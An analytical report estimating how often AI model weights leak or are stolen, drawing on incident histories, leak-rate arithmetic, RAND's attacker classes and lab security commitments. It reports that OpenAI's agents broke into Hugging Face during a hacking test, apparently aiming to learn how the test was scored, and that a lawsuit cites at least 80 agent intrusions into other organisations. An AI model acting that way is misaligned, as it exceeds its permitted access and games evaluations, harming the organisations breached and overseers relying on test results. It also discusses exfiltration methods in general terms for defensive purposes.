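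The stolen details could still help someone who later obtained the weights, because a forum for a model's engineers is a good place to learn about its architecture. After the incident, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, but denied that his security concerns were the reason and disputed his description of its security.

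In October 2024 OpenAI announced that a phishing attack on its staff had failed. SweetSpecter, a group that OpenAI suspected was based in China, had emailed employees at their work and private addresses. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file containing malware for controlling the recipient's computer. OpenAI said its defences had kept the messages out of work inboxes.

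OpenAI kept quiet about an attack that had succeeded, then announced one that it had stopped. It had an innocent reason for the announcement, since a warning about fake support requests helps other companies. But if companies usually behave this way, the public record will make their defences look better than they are.

Microsoft is relevant here because it hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* briefly mentions "an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems", which could refer to either of two break-ins.

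In the first, a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read Microsoft customers' email in May and June 2023. The key let the group forge proof that it had already logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected people. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft disclosed it in July, about two months after it began. When the board reported in 2024, the company still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

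There is no sign that this group looked for AI models. But Microsoft had strong reasons to protect the key, and it found out about the theft only because a customer noticed someone using the key. If a thief ran stolen weights on a private computer, the company that owned the weights might have no such clue.

In the second break-in, hackers working for Russian intelligence guessed the password of an old test account in November 2023 and used it to reach the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders and security and legal staff. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024 and told the public a week later. It said at first that it had no evidence of access to source code or AI systems, but in March it reported that the hackers had used information from the emails to access some of its source code. Microsoft has not said that they reached any weights, though its first account was incomplete.

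OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

Most of the models on Hugging Face are free to download, so copying them would not be theft. The company also stores private models for customers, and losing those would matter more. The agents' apparent aim gives little reason to think they copied any private models, but a complete record of their downloads would be stronger evidence. It is also uncertain whether the intruders who reached unfinished customer weights at Fireworks AI in October 2026 copied them.

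Companies can also leak valuable files by accident, without an intruder. CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* describes how Anthropic exposed 2,000 internal files and about 500,000 lines of source code during a software update, which it blamed on human error. People quickly copied the code to GitHub, and Anthropic's takedown requests did little to stop it from spreading. The code was for Claude Code, a program that lets Claude work on a user's software. The leak did not include Claude's weights, whose size would have made them much harder to include by mistake.

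Headlines about this episode make it easy to confuse different events. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the source code leak and "AI Model Theft" in the same title. The alleged theft was distillation, which Anthropic accused Chinese firms of carrying out through networks of accounts, so a count of stolen models based on such titles would be too high by at least one.

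### Employees who took files

The most detailed public evidence about theft by an insider comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, beginning in May 2022. The documents described the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together to train and run models. The charges did not include the theft of any weights. While still at Google, Ding was negotiating a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another.

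According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google's security systems did not detect this for well over a year. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work.

Google noticed nothing until Ding uploaded more files from China in December 2023. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of an AI company. It locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they had started. The FBI searched his home in January 2024, and the case became public when he was arrested that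 March.

Ding's case shows that design secrets are hard to protect from employees. One of the world's most experienced technology companies overlooked him for more than a year and a half, and it caught him partly because he was careless. The case is weaker evidence about the theft of weights, because Ding pasted documents into a note-taking program, which nobody could do with a large model's weights.

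The American company xAI made a similar accusation in August 2025, when it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train its Grok models. xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. It also says he deleted records to hide the copying and later admitted to taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

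These are one party's allegations in a civil case, and a temporary order does not decide whether they are true. xAI described the material as technology that could save a competitor years of work, which could mean code, training methods or a model. xAI went to court just over a month after the alleged copying, so the public learned of this case much sooner than of Ding's. Companies have reason to act quickly in such disputes because a court order is most useful before the employee starts the new job.

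### The known cases compared

In the table below, "no" means that the company, a court or people close to the case described what the intruder or employee took and did not mention weights. Outsiders may not have checked these accounts.

| Case | What the person or group reached | Weights taken? | Who says so | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Code repositories and an image model | Yes | NovelAI's takedown notices, users | Days |
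| Linwei Ding at Google, from May 2022 | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data-centre software | No | Prosecutors and a jury | About 22 months |
| OpenAI staff forum, early 2023 | Discussions of its technology | No | Two unnamed people, through The New York Times | Over a year |
| Email of Microsoft's customers, 2023 | Email of 22 organisations | No | Microsoft and a government panel | About two months |
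| Microsoft's own email, from November 2023 | Staff email and some source code | No | Microsoft | About two months |
| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | Nothing, apparently | No | OpenAI | Probably months |
| Xuechen Li at xAI, July 2025 | Confidential files (alleged) | Unknown | xAI | About a month |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code published by mistake | No | Anthropic | At once |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The company's servers | Unknown | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR | Three days |
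| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customer data, including unfinished weights | Unknown | Fireworks AI | Days |

The only clear "yes" is for NovelAI, whose model the thieves put online. If they had kept it, the public would have known only that NovelAI had lost some software and source code, and the correct entry would have been "unknown". Most of the "no" answers come from the companies themselves, which want to reassure customers and investors. Those answers may still be true, but Ding's is the only case in which a jury heard the evidence.

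The table also suggests that know-how has been easier to steal than weights, or at least that companies have noticed such thefts more often. Both the OpenAI hacker and Ding stole information about how to build AI systems. A competitor with plenty of computing power might even prefer know-how to weights, because it helps with the next model as well as the current one.

### A former employee's estimate

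Some insiders think that most cases have not become public. Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He also warned that such access would let China steal models at any time.

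Coxon supports his claim mainly with an argument about hiring. SpaceXAI is a defence contractor, so it must carry out strict background checks and limit the hiring of foreign nationals. He says OpenAI and Anthropic do very little vetting and have prioritised fast global recruitment over protection against espionage. NDTV does not report that he named a spy, produced a document or described an incident he had witnessed.

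Coxon worked at both companies, so he is in a position to know how they vetted people like him. If he is right about the vetting, a foreign intelligence service could fairly easily have placed or recruited someone, but that doesn't show that one did. A researcher would not normally see the results of internal investigations, and the 90% is Coxon's own degree of confidence and isn't based on a count or calculation.

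His claim could also be true and still be weak evidence that weights have been stolen. In a company with thousands of employees, one person passing on gossip about research plans would make it true. To steal a model, that person would need access to the weights and a way to move a very large file without anyone noticing. Ding's case makes it easy to believe that an employee would pass on research information, but no public case yet shows a spy stealing model weights from a leading developer.

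### Khanna's request to five companies

Coxon's suspicion goes beyond the public record, but information from the companies could help test it. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote to five AI companies and asked each to disclose all known attempts to steal its model weights.

Khanna's letters asked about attempted thefts as well as successful ones. If asked only about successful thefts, a company that has never lost a model could truthfully answer "none", whether it had faced two attacks or two thousand. Two thousand failed attacks would be real evidence that its defences work, at least against those attackers, but two would be weak evidence.

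By 7 October, the companies had had only a week to reply. A single congressman's letter cannot force them to answer, as a committee's subpoena could. They also have some fair reasons to hold back, because a detailed account of a failed attack could help the next attacker. But they could report how many attempts there were, how far each one got and whether outsiders or employees were responsible without revealing much about their defences. Even a complete answer would leave out any attempt that a company had not detected. Microsoft, for example, could not have listed the theft of its signing key until the State Department noticed that someone was reading the department's email.

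## What leakage rate the record supports

Model weights are sometimes leaked or stolen, but a list of cases doesn't show how often. Calculating a rate also requires the number of models that could have leaked or been stolen, and nobody seems to have counted them. LLaMA and Miqu became famous because they leaked. When every recipient of a gated model keeps the weights private, reporters have nothing to write about. Anyone who judges gated release by its famous cases will therefore conclude that it always fails.

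The list of cases is also incomplete, and it is less complete for state thefts than for leaks because spies hide what they take. Suppose there were ten leaks and ten state thefts, and all ten leaks became public but only one theft did. Leaks would make up 91% of the public cases but only half of the actual total. Any such difference in disclosure makes states look less active than they are.

Gated and closed models need separate estimates because each is missing different data. Public leaks of gated models are easy to spot, but the main unknown is how many gated releases never leaked. For the leading closed models, the companies and years are easy to count, but thefts may have stayed secret.

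### Gated releases

If each of n recipients leaks a model with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, the chance is 1% with ten recipients and 63% with a thousand.

If each of LLaMA's 4,000 recipients had only a one-in-5,800 chance of leaking the files, a leak was as likely as not. Meta could have picked very trustworthy people and still faced those odds.

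The formula leaves out time, and LLaMA leaked after only seven days. If all 4,000 people had the files for the whole week, they held them for a combined 77 years or so. One leak in that time is a rate of about 1.3% per recipient per year. The true rate was probably higher, since Meta is unlikely to have approved everyone on the first day.

Miqu leaked within four months of the end of its main training in September 2023. If Mistral gave it to five customers straight away, that is one leak in 1.7 customer-years, or 0.6 per customer per year, more than 40 times LLaMA's rate. This doesn't mean that Mistral's customers were less trustworthy than Meta's researchers, because each customer was a company. If about 46 people at each company could access the file, the rate per person would be the same as LLaMA's. So n should be the number of people who can copy the weights.

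Both estimates come from models that leaked, so they are probably too high for gated releases in general. Meta began offering the language model OPT-175B to researchers on request in May 2022, and no public leak or hack had occurred by the start of 2023, nearly eight months later. The 57 people who answered *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had put the chance of one by then at 1%. Meta's next gated model, LLaMA, leaked within a week. OPT-175B was probably less tempting because hardly any hobbyist could have run it. It takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, whereas volunteers soon had the smallest LLaMA working on ordinary computers.

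AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules, is harder to classify. Google released it to academics on 11 November 2024, according to an update to its *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024). Applicants request the weights through a form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, and may use them only if they receive them directly from Google. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?*, whose description cites LLaMA, gave a leak in the first weeks an 11% chance.

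By September 2026 a compressed copy of the AlphaFold 3 weights was openly available on the Hugging Face page of LocalFold, a program that runs such models in a web browser. The page carries a warning that DeepMind's terms still apply, but it doesn't state whether Google agreed to the upload. The copy is a leak only if Google did not agree, in which case this gate failed within 22 months. Outsiders can't see whether Google gave permission, so they can't tell whether to count the copy as a leak.

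The assumption that recipients act independently also needs care, mainly because some circumstances affect all of them at once. Hobbyists badly wanted LLaMA, for example, so all its recipients were tempted to leak it in the same week. It matters little that some recipients are more careless than others, because the overall risk depends roughly on the sum of their individual risks.

Suppose half of all gated models are tempting, with p at 0.2%, and nobody would bother to leak the other half. The average p is still 0.1%, but the chance that a release to a thousand people leaks falls from 63% to 43%, which is the average of 87% for the tempting models and zero for the rest. A developer deciding whether to gate a powerful model should probably use the 87% figure, since people will want that model.

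### Leading closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released the weights of their strongest models since at least 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. By the start of December 2026, that period comes to just over 3.7 years, or about 11.2 company-years across the three. No theft of those weights has become public.

The theft rate can be above zero even if the record contains no thefts, just as a die can go three rolls without landing on six. Statisticians estimate the highest rate reasonably compatible with such a record by dividing three by the record's length, a shortcut called the rule of three.

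The reasoning resembles that for gated models. If thefts happen at random, at an average rate of r per company-year, the chance of none in T company-years is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on r is 3/T. The record shows no thefts in 11.2 company-years, so the bound is 3/11.2, or about 0.27 thefts per company-year.

A bound of 0.27 is not very reassuring, because at that rate at least one of the three companies would lose a model in about 55% of years. The record rules out little more than very frequent thefts that become public.

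The calculation also assumes that every theft becomes public. If only a quarter do, the 11.2 company-years count as only 2.8, and the bound rises to 1.07 thefts per company-year. At that rate, there would have been about 12 thefts since GPT-4's release. On average, three would have become public, but there is a 5% chance that none would.

One confirmed theft would raise the bound by more than half. The 3 in the rule would become 4.74, so the bound with perfect detection would rise from 0.27 to 0.42. The simplest estimate of the rate would rise from zero to 1/11.2, or 0.09.

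| Share of thefts that become public | Upper bound with no known theft (per company-year) | Upper bound with one known theft (per company-year) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Half | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| A quarter | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| One in seven | 1.88 | 2.96 |

The date of a confirmed theft would also matter. If weight thefts usually stay secret for a year, as the break-in at OpenAI's staff forum did, outsiders can learn almost nothing yet from the last twelve months. Leaving those months out reduces the record to 8.2 company-years and raises the first bound in the table from 0.27 to 0.37.

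Counting models instead of companies would lower the bound without adding any information. If each company had guarded ten models throughout, the record would cover 112 model-years, and the bound would fall to 0.027 thefts per model-year. But a company's models share its staff and much of its security, so an intruder who reaches one may be able to copy them all. The number of models also depends on whether each size, update and saved copy counts separately, so anyone could lower the bound further by counting more of them.

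Company-years have a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's models were worth less to a thief in 2023 than in 2026, and its defences have changed. The rule of three assumes a constant rate, so the lack of a known leak from OpenAI in 2023 is weak evidence about 2027.

The rate also depends on which companies are counted. Adding xAI would lengthen the record by about three years, but it would also bring in the company's unresolved accusation against Xuechen Li. Including every company with a closed model would add the theft from NovelAI and an unknown number of small companies that have lost nothing.

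### How many thefts come to light

The public learns of a theft only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. If half of all thefts are noticed and half of those are disclosed, the public learns of a quarter.

Nobody has measured either share. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a *Wall Street Journal* article from October 2026, quotes a rule of thumb from Randy Watt, whose firm does security assessments: "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He said this after prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". Taken literally, Watt's rule means that companies catch one spy in seven, the rate in the last row of the table. But he was talking about spies in general, and his firm benefits when companies worry about them.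 A thief moving terabytes of weights is also probably easier to notice than one listening to meetings.

That advantage depends on somebody watching the network. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about controls so lax that foreign governments could get sensitive information with relative ease. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and two of the sources said it had begun to change its approach. According to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox report, the recording device sat in the room for days before anyone found it. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed any weights, but a company with poor records of who copies what could truthfully say the same after a theft.

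There is better evidence that companies can know about a break-in for a long time without the public hearing of it. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its AI agents' intrusions into other organisations' systems, citing at least 80 incidents. Inc. Russia reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, and most of the incidents had not been public before. OpenAI rejects the accusation that it systematically neglects safety. The incidents weren't thefts of weights, but OpenAI and the organisations it notified could have announced them and mostly seem not to have.

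Disclosure may become more common as AI companies sell shares to the public. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing in which Anthropic, before its stock-market listing in November 2026, told investors that people using false identities had sought jobs there. A listed company that hid the loss of its most valuable product would risk shareholder lawsuits, but it can only disclose a loss it has noticed.

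### Two explanations for the missing copies

No copy of GPT-4, Claude or Gemini is known to be circulating publicly. Restricting access to the weights may be enough to stop the kind of person who would publish them, or capable thieves may have taken weights and kept quiet. Both explanations could be true, because they concern different people.

The first explanation has fairly strong support. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) assumes that around 1,000 employees at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic can work with the weights. If the same is true of Google, staff at the three companies have had access for a total of about 11,200 person-years. At the rate estimated for LLaMA's recipients, they would have leaked a model about 146 times, but no such leak has appeared. The rule of three puts their rate below 0.027% per person per year, nearly fifty times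 lower than the rate for LLaMA's recipients.

The 1,000 is an assumption, and LLaMA leaked unusually fast. But even with 100 such employees at each company, LLaMA's rate would have produced about 15 public leaks. Employees have well-paid jobs to lose, and they handle the weights on machines their employer controls. LLaMA's recipients could download the files at home, and many probably had little to fear from Meta.

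This comparison says very little about spies, who would not publish what they took. Other evidence could help show whether quiet thefts have happened.

One possible sign of theft is a rival's model that resembles a closed one too closely. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and two copies with the same weights give nearly identical probabilities for any text. A distilled model picks up the original's habits but would not match its probabilities that closely. The test works only if the thief offers the model to outsiders and lets them see those probabilities, so it would miss a stolen model that an intelligence service runs only internally.

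The behaviour of Chinese AI companies is weak evidence that they have not benefited from stolen weights. American agencies accuse six of them of distilling American models on a huge scale. A company that had a model's weights would have less reason to collect its answers through accounts it could lose, because it could generate the same answers on its own machines. However, an intelligence service might have stolen a model and not shared it with these companies, to protect its source.

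Friendly break-ins could give more direct evidence, because the people who carry them out have no reason to hide their success. Lebanon24's article reports that ethical hackers, who look for weaknesses so they can be fixed, reached OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours, and that the founders of a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal messages in under 12 hours. Neither group is reported to have obtained weights. If testers tried specifically to copy weights, and the companies published both failures and successes, outsiders could estimate how often an attempt works and how often anyone notices. If testers repeatedly succeeded without being noticed, the absence of known thefts would be almost useless as evidence.

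Companies' records would also help, especially those of intruders who reached the machines that store the weights. A prosecution, a defector or a declassified intelligence report would help too, but these may take many years to arrive.

### What forecasters expected

Several groups have forecast thefts of weights, and their probabilities can be converted into rates and compared with the bounds. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* put the chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose such a theft before 2027 at 41%. About seven months remained, which for four companies makes 2.3 company-years, so that probability implied about 0.23 disclosed thefts per company-year.

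A rate of 0.23 is only just below the 0.27 bound. If that had been the rate since GPT-4's release, the chance of no known theft would have been only 8%. The traders may have thought the danger was growing, or the price in a small play-money market may have been too high. An automated trader that bet against the theft put the chance at 18%, which implies a rate of about 0.09, low enough that having no known theft would be unsurprising.

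Forecasts over a longer period imply lower rates. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier* showed a 57% chance of a theft or leak before 2030, based on answers from six people. By August 2025 the figure was 68%. Spread over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, these forecasts imply about 0.06 and 0.09 incidents per company-year. The question also covers leaks and other leading developers, so the implied rate of theft at these three companies is lower still.

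These forecasts mostly concern events that become public, so the bound that assumes perfect detection is the right comparison. If a quarter of thefts become known, a rate of 0.09 known thefts per company-year implies a total rate of 0.36, or about one theft a year across the three companies.

The same caution applies to the possibility that OpenAI's agents copied weights during the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. In September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that somebody would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken OpenAI weights. The chance that the agents took weights could be higher, because confirmation also requires evidence and somebody willing to publish it.

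Dean forecasts a scenario in which China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027 and the American government finds out within a month. One theft among three companies in the nearly two years after he wrote is a rate of about 0.18 per company-year, which is again compatible with the record. The government might also keep such a theft secret. Dean polled security professionals at workshops and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. He takes this as a sign that current security is far from adequate. People who attend workshops on AI security may be more worried than most of their colleagues.

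Dean also assumes that about 0.5% of the staff with access to a leading American company's most sensitive information are secretly passing some of it to China. If 1,000 employees have that access, the formula for gated models gives a 99% chance that at least one is a spy. Like Jacob Coxon's 90%, that figure is about spies rather than stolen weights. The spies Dean describes mostly pass on research secrets, which take up about a billionth as much space as the weights.

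The rate of theft depends on how often thieves try as well as how often they succeed. Dean's standard for good security is a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights within two months. A company that met this standard and faced six such attempts a year would lose a model about 0.3 times a year. A company that stopped only half of all attempts but faced one every two years would lose a model 0.25 times a year. Both rates are close to the 0.27 bound, so we can't tell from a clean record whether the companies' defences are strong or the most capable thieves have rarely tried.

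## Whether weights can be defended against a state

The public record cannot show how good the companies' defences are, so much of the remaining evidence is the judgement of people who break into computer systems or protect them for a living. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on interviews with 32 people, though its conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were AI experts who had worked at leading companies, and two specialised in insider threats.

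RAND also collected examples of real attacks on computer systems of all kinds. It used these and the interviews to compile a list of 38 methods, or "attack vectors", that could help somebody steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to sending soldiers into the data centre. RAND listed a method if it found a real case in which the method had worked, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret.

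### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level.

| Class | Rough size of one operation | Examples | Level that should stop most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security knowledge, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
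| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or else an insider | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Many state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
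| OC5 | 1,000 specialists who are years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that matter most to the most capable states | SL5 |

Employees are in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although an employee has much less money and much more access.

The same state can run operations of different classes. According to RAND, the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether a company can protect its weights against China, for example, therefore depends partly on how many other targets China's intelligence services want more.

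The security levels build on one another, so a company at SL3 has also done everything that SL1 and SL2 require.

- SL1 stops amateurs. A company can reach it with ordinary commercial products, a reputable cloud provider and a second proof of identity besides the password.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who are not making a special effort. The company follows the industry's best practices everywhere, keeps its weights on servers instead of laptops, and has outsiders review its security. This level does not cover insiders.
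- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. The company assumes that an attacker already has some access, so staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard. An intruder has to get past two independent layers of security.
- SL4 stops most ordinary state operations. The company no longer trusts software alone and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. There are four independent layers.
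- SL5 should stop most top-priority state operations. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Somebody supervises everyone who enters, and there are eight independent layers.

RAND says that a system at any of its first four security levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to stop, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5, the highest level.

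A security level that stops most attacks may not be enough against an opponent who keeps trying. If a company stops 90% of OC4 operations and faces ten independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

### How the experts rated the strongest attackers

RAND's experts rated how likely each method is to work for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means the method has at most a 20% chance of working in a single operation, and a 5 means a chance above 80%. The number of high ratings shows how quickly attackers' options grow from one class to the next.

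| Class | Methods with more than a 60% chance (out of 38) | Methods with more than an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2 | 2 | 0 |
| OC3 | 13 | 2 |
| OC4 | 18 | 9 |
| OC5 | 29 | 20 |

OC5 attackers got the top rating for all four ways of running their own code on a victim's machines, including the use of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). They also got it for all five methods that work through people, such as bribery, extortion and placing a spy in a job. The experts gave criminal syndicates 60 to 80% for bribery but no more than 20% for placing a spy.

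Even disconnecting a network from the internet would probably not keep OC5 attackers out. The experts gave them a 60 to 80% chance of getting in, compared with 20 to 40% for OC4 attackers. They thought OC5 attackers would probably fail at only two methods, taking over a site by military force and planting a weakness in the victim's access control system.

Some attack methods are practical only for states. In its text, RAND counts eight that are probably out of reach for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although its ratings show nine. A company that prepares only for criminals might not plan for these methods.

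Each percentage is the chance that a method brings an attacker closer to the weights of a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 security, not the chance that the attacker steals them. A thief who needs three steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, would complete all three about half the time. But if a thief can try five independent routes, each with only a 20% chance of leading to the weights, at least one would work about two-thirds of the time. RAND did not estimate how many steps a theft would take or how many routes a particular company leaves open.

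### Why an internet connection was too much

RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and it singled out models that interact with the internet.

Weights are hard to defend against a state because the company has to serve customers. It can keep a spare copy of its weights offline, but the copies that answer requests have to run on machines that exchange data with the outside world. Every program between the customer and the weights may contain a flaw. A state with a large stock of zero-days, which are flaws the defenders do not know about and so cannot repair, can look for one that works at each layer.

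One remedy would be a device that holds the weights and answers questions but cannot release the weights. Banks already protect secret keys with similar devices called hardware security modules. But a key is tiny, while a large model fills terabytes and needs many processors working together, so RAND called for developing new devices for this purpose. It also recommended limiting the physical capacity of the connections between the weights and the outside world, and using separate networks for training and research.

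RAND wrote that these measures might take "significant time (e.g., five years)", giving the figure as an example without showing a calculation. Five years from the study's publication would be 2029, but RAND was unsure whether companies would do the work without pressure. The estimate is therefore a reason to start early and a poor basis for predicting that models will be safe in 2029.

The study mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND notes that protecting weights is much harder for a company if its own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

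### What the experts could and could not know

The ratings are good evidence about which attacks a company should take seriously. Experts from different backgrounds largely agreed about attackers up to OC3. RAND also disregarded any opinion that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that criminals could not use a method they had already used.

The experts' opinions about state attackers are less reliable. They disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, and most commented on fewer than half of the methods, so a rating may reflect a few people's views. RAND describes each rating as a rough centre of opinion rather than a true average.

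Experts disagreed most about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. More interviews might not settle the matter, because the people who know most about state hacking usually cannot discuss it.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company must cut the number to a few dozen at most. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading company can work with the weights, which suggests how large the cut could be.

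RAND thinks that assessments like its own are more likely to underestimate the threat than to exaggerate it. Many of the national security experts said that most of the state attacks they knew about had never become public. There is also some reason to suspect the opposite bias, since people who spend their careers on the worst attackers may overestimate how common they are. Published numbers confirm that states operate on a large scale but provide little information about AI. RAND cites 231 American cyber operations in 2011 and an FBI director's suggestion that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. That would be enough people for many OC5 operations, so the scarce resources are probably rare skills and secret tools, which lose their value once a victim discovers them.

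*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed, and their answers suggest that the main technical problems remain unsolved. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a processor's memory so that even the people who run the machine cannot read it, was fourth on their list. A tamper-proof module for weights, much like the one RAND had called for, was eighth. RAND's experts had overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step, although it was not yet ready for general use.

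The first item on the newer list was a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states. Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies face state threats "that exceed what any single company can address alone". This supports RAND's view, but not independently, because two of RAND's 2024 authors also worked on the newer paper. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations.

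### How the size of the file helps the defender

A thief who has reached the weights still has to get them out. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

A slower transfer gives defenders more time to notice it. If they have a 2% chance of spotting it each day, a thief who needs 93 days would finish undetected about 15% of the time, while one who needs 2.2 hours would almost always succeed.

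For this reason, RAND included hardware limits on outgoing data in SL4. The experts argued fiercely over whether a company could limit the flow without getting in customers' way, as supporters thought, or whether the limits would fail and badly damage legitimate use. The answer probably depends partly on the product. A page of text is only a few kilobytes, so a text service can manage with a much tighter limit than one that sends out video. Compressing the weights weakens the protection that their size gives, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

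A slow connection also doesn't stop somebody from carrying a copy out of the building. In *Security*, a 2025 conference talk, Lisa Thiergart said that AI companies' researchers sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops. A company that allowed this would fall short of SL2, and its limits on data leaving the main servers would not protect those copies.

### Which attackers the companies say they can stop

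Five American developers publish security commitments for their most capable models, but the commitments are hard to compare because they use different terms. None of the five developers seems to claim SL5.

Anthropic has been the most specific about which attackers its protections don't cover. When it introduced its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said they should stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as employees who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Those employees are best placed to copy the weights, so ASL-3 covered only part of what RAND expects at SL3.

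Anthropic has since changed how it makes such promises. Its first policy, in 2023, consisted of what it calls "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of weights. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it could not prepare adequate safeguards in time. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it argued mainly that if it stopped on its own, less careful companies would take the lead.

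Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its version in force since 8 July, makes recommendations for the whole industry and refers to a separate roadmap for the company's own plans. The roadmap lists preventing the "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of Anthropic's models among the company's main goals, but a company can miss a goal without consequences more easily than it can break a promise to pause.

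OpenAI makes the broadest statement. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (2026) that a spokeswoman said in autumn 2026 that the company's security programme protects against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. But a company can invest in protection against states without being able to stop them, and she did not say what share of such attacks OpenAI expects to defeat.

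Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These targets depend on what a model can do, so outsiders cannot learn from them how well Google protects its current models.

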